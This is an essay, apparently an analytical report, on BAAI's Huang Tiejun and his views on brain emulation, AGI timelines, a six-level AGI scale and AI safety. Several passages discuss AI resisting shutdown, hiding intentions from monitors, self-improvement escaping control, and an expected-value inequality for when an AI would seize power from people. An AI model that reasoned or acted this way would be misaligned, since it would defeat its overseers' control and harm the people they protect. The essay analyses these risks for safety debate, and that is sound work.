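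Brainμ 1.0, BAAI's large model of brain signals, takes in many kinds of recording, including those from scalp electrodes, blood-flow scans and probes that pick up individual neurons. According to Zhidongxi's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026), it can turn brain signals into text, images or sound, and vice versa. This could be useful to doctors and people who use brain-computer interfaces, and could help emulation indirectly, since a builder needs recordings to check a copy against. But predicting a brain's signals doesn't reveal its wiring. A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, and many different circuits could produce the same recording.

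### Objections

A wiring map leaves out the molecules that drift through the tissue and let neurons influence one another even when no synapse connects them. The same circuit can behave differently depending on which of these molecules are present. A defender of emulation can reply that a model needs only the details that affect behaviour, and that its builders can add more when it fails. This is reasonable for a worm, but for a human brain it could mean measuring many more quantities without knowing beforehand which ones matter.

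**A map of the brain records its structure at a single moment.** Poo Mu-ming, the neuroscientist behind the synaptic learning rule, told a Beijing seminar in May 2017 that the brain's network goes through "significant structural changes over decades" (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017). Huang's plan allows for change because it includes synapses that learn, but a rule that adjusts existing connections doesn't determine when a brain should grow new ones.

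The evidence on how much we can learn from a static map is mixed. Nearly four decades after biologists mapped the worm's nervous system, BAAI's model still covered fewer than half of its neurons. But in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain using its wiring map, simple integrate-and-fire neurons and estimates of which connections excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. So wiring can explain some behaviour without much chemistry, at least for a quick reflex. Wiring alone is less likely to explain hunger or memory, which depend on the animal's recent past.

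Huang's own example of the Wright brothers does little to support copying, because their aeroplane didn't copy a bird. It had fixed wings and a propeller.

The history of AI supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues observe that deep learning has become less like the nervous system over time, and that its simplified neurons suit computers and are easy to stack into very large networks. When researchers borrowed from the brain, they usually took one idea at a time. For example, studies of the visual cortex of cats and monkeys inspired the layered networks that later learned to recognise images. Huang's best reply is about efficiency. According to the 2019 review, TrueNorth, an IBM chip with a million spiking neurons, ran on 65 milliwatts. That is a strong reason to imitate how neurons signal, but not to copy a particular brain.

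**A proof about spiking networks gives little reason to think that an ordinary computer couldn't emulate a biological brain.** Huang and his co-authors ask whether brain-like hardware could do things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do, in which case an ordinary computer might be unable to run a mind. They cite Wolfgang Maass's proof that spiking networks can do everything a Turing machine can, and his view that they can do more. The proof relies on storing a string of binary digits in the gap between two rhythms, and every extra digit requires finer timing. Storing 40 digits within a 10-millisecond cycle would require precision of about nine millionths of a billionth of a second. Real neurons are noisy, and their spikes last one or two milliseconds.

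### Looking for a better structure than the Transformer

By June 2026, when he called for a return to "structure determines function", Huang was looking to biology for any structure that could outperform the Transformer, not just a copy of the brain. He cited five years of BAAI simulations, including those of the retina, the worm and the heart. He also kept the other principle in his biological scheme, "function shapes structure", and said that future systems should train on more realistic perception of their environment.

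This position is easier to defend than the case for whole-brain emulation because it doesn't require a complete human connectome. A partial copy could be useful if it revealed a circuit that learns from less data or uses less power. But this approach gives up the main attraction of emulation, which is that a faithful copy should work because the original does. Engineers who adapt an animal's circuit to a new use have to test whether it still helps. A fly's wiring evolved for flying, feeding and mating, so it seems more likely to improve a robot than a chatbot.

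## When AGI arrives and how it could be made safe, route by route

Since 2015, Huang has given dates for the arrival of advanced AI that range from "already" to about 2045. They conflict less than they seem to, because he was usually forecasting different things.

### The forecasts

Logogram reports Huang's earliest forecasts. In his 2015 article on the "superbrain", he argued from exponential trends in technology that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Also in 2015, he expected AGI on analogue hardware, whose circuits work with continuous quantities, by about 2045. In 2024 he said that in 20 years AI would perceive the world like humans, do anything humans can do and be orders of magnitude faster, and he wondered what would be left for people to do.

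| Date and venue | Forecast | Kind of AI meant | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, "superbrain" article | People will know whether machines can surpass them | A machine that matches or surpasses the brain | 2025 |
| 2015, reported by Logogram | AGI on analogue hardware | Human-level machine intelligence | About 2045 |
| 2021, co-written paper on AGI security | Brain analysis detailed enough to guide a neurocomputer | AGI with consciousness and values | About 2041 |
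| 2024, reported by Logogram | AI perceives like humans and can do all they do | Every human ability, at far higher speed | About 2044 |
| 2026, interview with The Intellectual | AGI exists "to a certain extent" | Many kinds of task, no self-awareness | Now |
| 13 June 2026, session with reporters | Robots match people at everyday physical work | Practical common sense in a body | 2028–29 |
| 13 June 2026, closing talk at the BAAI Conference | Superhuman embodied AI | Physical ability beyond humans | About 2035 |

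Only the forecast for 2025 can be checked so far, and it was fairly accurate. Huang now thinks that machines are passing people in cognition, though he expects superhuman bodies to take about nine more years. He was less accurate about the method, since large models reached that level of cognition before any copy of a brain did. The forecast was also easy to meet, because Huang said that people would know the answer without saying what it would be.

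When Huang says AGI already exists, he is using the looser of his two senses of the term. The 2045 date in his 2024 forecast still applies to the stricter sense, which requires human-like perception and every human ability.

Huang told 智东西 that his robot forecast compares robots with a person who does physical work, not a scientist. He also wants robots to match human sensitivity and efficiency. A person in the dark can notice a single flash of light without processing a million pixels 30 times a second, and he thinks robots should be able to do this within two or three years too. But he said that work on a fully general robot brain has no end point, and that a world model that includes atoms and proteins may take a long time.

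Wang Zhongyuan expects world models to take at least several more years, which is slower than Huang's estimate. Huang believes a general robot needs a world model, so both estimates can be right only if robots become competent at everyday tasks well before a world model is complete. Galbot's founder, Wang He, is closer to Huang. 郭添 reports that Wang He expects embodied AI to go from its GPT-2 stage to its ChatGPT stage in two years. He also said that a serious attempt needs around ten million hours of data and more than 10 billion yuan in a single year. Galbot has raised 7 billion in total, so his timetable depends on money the company doesn't yet have.

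### Levels 0 to 5

Huang presented a scale of AGI development at the BAAI Conference in June 2024 and again in his closing talk two years later, which 环球网 summarises. The routes column below is an interpretation, since the summary doesn't show Huang assigning levels to routes.

| Level | What AI can do | When | Huang's risk or consequence | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cognition below human level | Past | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | Large models |
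| 1 | Superhuman cognition | Now | People choose between "lying flat" and "rational trust" | Large models |
| 2 | Superhuman embodiment | About 2035 | People can no longer control it physically | Embodied AI |
| 3 | Perception and cognition combine to produce consciousness | No date | "The rise of the machines" | Large models and embodied AI together, or brain emulation |
| 4 | Self-awareness | No date | Humans may become an inferior species | Brain emulation most directly |
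| 5 | Independence from human knowledge and brain architecture | No date | AGI may explore the universe alone | None as it stands |

"Lying flat" is Chinese slang for giving up on effort, so the worry at Level 1 is that people will stop thinking for themselves. At Level 5, AI would no longer need human knowledge, which large models learn from, or the brain's architecture, which emulation copies. That leaves learning from its own actions, so an embodied system that also redesigned its own structure would be the most likely to reach Level 5.

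The 2024 forecast of AI that perceives as humans do resembles Level 3 more than Level 2, so Huang may expect conscious machines in the 2040s. He has not assigned that date to a level on the scale.

The order of the levels is open to question. Huang told reporters in June 2026 that AI doesn't yet have human-like consciousness in the narrow sense, but already behaves in ways that resemble conscious responses. He judges general intelligence by behaviour, and if he judged consciousness the same way, part of Level 3 would have arrived before Level 2.

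A system doesn't need inner experience to be dangerous. A robot pursuing a badly chosen reward could resist being switched off without feeling anything, because it earns no reward while it is off. Huang suggested a more practical meaning of self-awareness when the reporters asked about automated research. He said until AI is self-aware, no discovery can be entirely its own, because somebody still has to decide which problem to solve. On that reading, the danger at Level 4 is a machine that sets its own goals, and developers could test for that without settling what consciousness is.

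### Large models: living with a black box

On 12 June 2026 Huang held a public conversation about AI's future with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. China Youth Daily's *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (2026) reports that, when asked how people could keep AI agents under control and ensure that they do good, Huang replied that words like "control" and "ensure" are unrealistic (translated). Agents are black boxes, he said, but so are humans, and the two will have to find new forms of consensus and cooperation. According to the Economic Observer's *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* (2026), Huang thinks people can't control AI or guarantee that it will benefit only them.

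People live safely among others whose minds they can't read, but they have help that they wouldn't have with AI. Humans have similar brains and needs, so we can guess what a stranger wants. Nobody can copy a criminal ten thousand times overnight, and the police think about as fast as the people they pursue. Huang has said that AI is frightening because of how much it learns and because it runs thousands of times faster than people. His comparison shows that cooperation doesn't require complete understanding, but it doesn't show that the arrangements people use with one another would work for AI.

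In a 2021 paper, Huang, Liu and their colleagues treat the black box as a more serious problem. For example, if doctors don't know which factors a computer considered when it diagnosed a patient, they can judge its reliability only from statistics. Huang and his colleagues also warn that good behaviour in early tests can't establish how a more capable system will behave later, because it could change strategy once it is strong enough.

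Huang also worries about dangers that don't involve a loss of control. According to Logogram, he distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the low-quality text that language models produce among the gradual dangers.

Wang Jian broadly agreed with Huang about control. He said that people can solve the problems they create, and that trying to understand AI could teach them about intelligence in general. He was less convinced by Huang's comparison of humans and AI to parents and children, who may quarrel but can't be separated. Wang answered that people are themselves children of nature and shouldn't be too arrogant. Huang's comparison is useful on timing, since parents have the most influence while a child is still weak. But a large model isn't born with a child's social instincts,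 so whatever values it has must come from its training.

### Embodied agents: stopping a robot before it acts

A day after calling control unrealistic, Huang gave reporters a much more reassuring account of robots. He said developers would never let a machine act outside a framework of rules. He said they can monitor its sensing, changes of state and actions, and that its intentions are completely transparent. In his account, every calculation leaves a chance to intervene, much as someone might stop a person who is about to act. He added that robots still need safeguards because they lack human reason and a sense of law.

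Some of this is right. A separate safety program can check a planned movement against limits on speed, force and position, whatever the reason for it. The program also has to be quick. An arm moving at 2 metres a second travels 50 centimetres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react. A program that reacts in a hundredth of a second allows only 2 centimetres, plus the braking distance.

Intentions are harder to monitor than movements. Engineers can record every number inside a neural network without knowing what the numbers mean, which is why Huang calls large models black boxes. A robot controlled by such a network has the same problem. If it reaches for a knife, the planned path of its hand doesn't show whether it means to slice bread or threaten someone.

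Huang's preference for a single world model could make this better or worse. In a system of separate parts, a monitor can read the messages that pass between them, such as a written plan, but a single network may have none. However, a world model predicts what will happen next, and if engineers can turn that prediction into a picture, they may see the harm before the robot causes it. They would still have to show that the robot bases its choice on the prediction in the picture.

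Huang expects robots to escape physical control at Level 2, by about 2035, so his reassurance can apply only to machines before then. He said that robots won't form deep intentions, such as a wish to attack, because their predictions and behaviour run on chips and software. But machines at Levels 2, 3 and 4 would presumably run on these too, so his argument, if it worked, would also rule out the dangers he assigns to those levels.

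The 2021 paper proposes a more careful version of the same plan. It describes the part of a system that holds its values as extremely difficult to constrain, so it recommends explicit rules for the part that chooses actions, with continuous monitoring and an outside means of interrupting the system. It also concludes that AGI should serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative, which would be safer but would rule out the trial and error of the embodied route.

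### Brain emulation: copying human values

Nobody can write a rule for every situation. The 2021 paper gives the example of a machine with the goal of making people smile, which it could achieve by making them happy or by stimulating their facial muscles. The paper therefore calls for AGI to have human values, so that it would avoid harm without an instruction for each case.

They argue that human values come from a genetic mechanism that evolved over millions of years and is adapted to the architecture of the human brain, so a machine can reproduce the mechanism only by emulating the whole brain.

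Logogram finds the paper meandering and sometimes confused. One of its examples is that the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give values to AGI just before arguing for emulation. These algorithms generate candidate rules at random and keep the ones that score well. A charitable reading is that such a search might produce some acceptable values, but only emulation would reproduce the full human set. However, the paper doesn't explain who or what would do the scoring, which is most of the difficulty in giving AGI values this way.

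Logogram also objects to the paper's claim that meta-learning, or learning how to learn, would make AI easier to interpret. The objection is sound because a general method of learning may be more abstract than the skills it produces, and so harder to understand. Logogram's complaint about "consciousness" matters more for Huang's scale. The paper treats human-like consciousness as something to develop in one place and as the source of uncontrollable behaviour in another.

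Brain emulation makes that conflict hard to avoid. A copy faithful enough to share human values would probably also share human self-awareness, which would take it straight to Level 4. It could also inherit ambition, fear of death and resentment of the people who own it. Values that are safe in one person may not be safe in a copy that thinks thousands of times faster. The 2021 paper describes a version of this risk, in which enhancing the intelligence of a well-motivated agent may change or destroy its motives.

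In 2015 Huang hoped that a superbrain would improve on human psychology rather than faithfully copy it. He wrote that it might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew whether it would be an angel or a devil. He is now interested in a different approach, borrowing better structures from biology. A circuit that makes learning more efficient could increase an AI's abilities without giving it any human values, so the safety argument for emulation doesn't apply to a partial copy.

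### Self-improving AI

Self-improvement could happen on any of the three routes, because an AI that can do AI research could work on its own data, body or structure. In June 2026, Huang called self-evolving AI "feasible but uncontrollable" (translated), although he doesn't want people to exaggerate the danger.

The 2021 paper gave a stronger warning. It said that people could control the initial system well, but that AGI might then design its own rules of evolution and improve much faster than people could manage. It said an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe, and called for humanity to design a controlled one. If Huang now believes that control is impossible, he has given up the paper's solution without explaining why the danger is smaller.

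Xue Lan, the dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, draws a different conclusion from a similar worry. In 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he suggests technical red lines for self-improving AI, modelled on the international rules against nuclear proliferation. This answers Huang's objection fairly well, because a red line only requires stopping developers from building a self-improving system, not controlling one, and governments already know how to regulate developers.

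In March 2024, Huang took part in a meeting of leading AI scientists in Beijing that BAAI worked on with the Safe AI Forum. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that those present, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called for red lines against catastrophic risks.

### From a pause to shields and coexistence

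Huang's proposals for making AGI safe have changed. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet come out. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model, o1.

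In the same 2025 interview, Huang argued for faster work on defence instead of slower development. He said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. This isn't a complete reversal, because a pause could have given people time to build the shields. The metaphor works best for misuse, where an attacker holds the spear and a defender holds the shield. It fits Level 2 less well, because there the spear itself is out of control. Huang has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen.

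By June 2026 Huang was emphasising "rational coexistence" (translated). He thinks AI and people may be able to live together because AI needs electricity and people need food. Different needs reduce conflict, but data centres and farms can still compete for land, water and energy.

Rationality doesn't guarantee peace either. Suppose an AI would gain G by seizing something that people control, has a probability p of succeeding, and would lose C if it failed. If it cares only about these outcomes, it will leave people alone when:

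p × G < (1 − p) × C

Suppose the gain from success, G, is 100 and the loss from failure, C, is 50. With a 10% chance of success, the AI's expected gain is 10 and its expected loss is 45, so it leaves people alone. With a 90% chance, the expected gain is 90 and the expected loss is 5, so it acts against them. Trade with people could make peace more attractive, but an AI at Level 2 or above would have a much better chance of success. Coexistence would then depend on people keeping some power to impose costs, or on the AI caring about them for their own sake. These are versions of the control and the human values that the 2021 paper called for.

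Other speakers in Beijing were less willing to give up on control. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety and governance institute there, told the World Peace Forum on 4 July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, as 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports. At the BAAI Conference itself, Turing Award winner Whitfield Diffie said that control by feedback works poorly, according to Zhidongxi. He said developers should instead write a formal specification, then the program, then a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and he expects AI to help with the proofs. Such proofs could strengthen Huang's shields in ordinary software, and perhaps in the program that limits a robot's movements. They are much harder to apply to a large model's goals, because nobody has a formal specification of "benefits people". Diffie also predicted that machine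 intelligence would surpass humans and run the world by 2050, so he evidently doesn't expect proofs to keep people in charge permanently.

### BAAI's own safety work

Logogram also argues that Huang's talk of shields doesn't match BAAI's work, since the institute has not been a major producer of safety research. BAAI's announcements at its June 2026 conference mostly support this. They covered models of images, molecules and brain signals, a robot brain, software for AI chips and four new agents. One agent identifies harmful proteins, which could help stop someone from using AI to make a biological weapon. The others help diagnose heart disease, carry out research and listen to conference talks.

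The protein agent is a real safeguard, and BAAI also deserves credit for its part in the 2024 meeting on red lines. But the agent deals with misuse, the danger Huang assigns to Level 0. None of the products announced that day was a tool for reading a large model's intentions or for keeping a superhuman robot under control, although by Huang's own timetable such robots are about nine years away.
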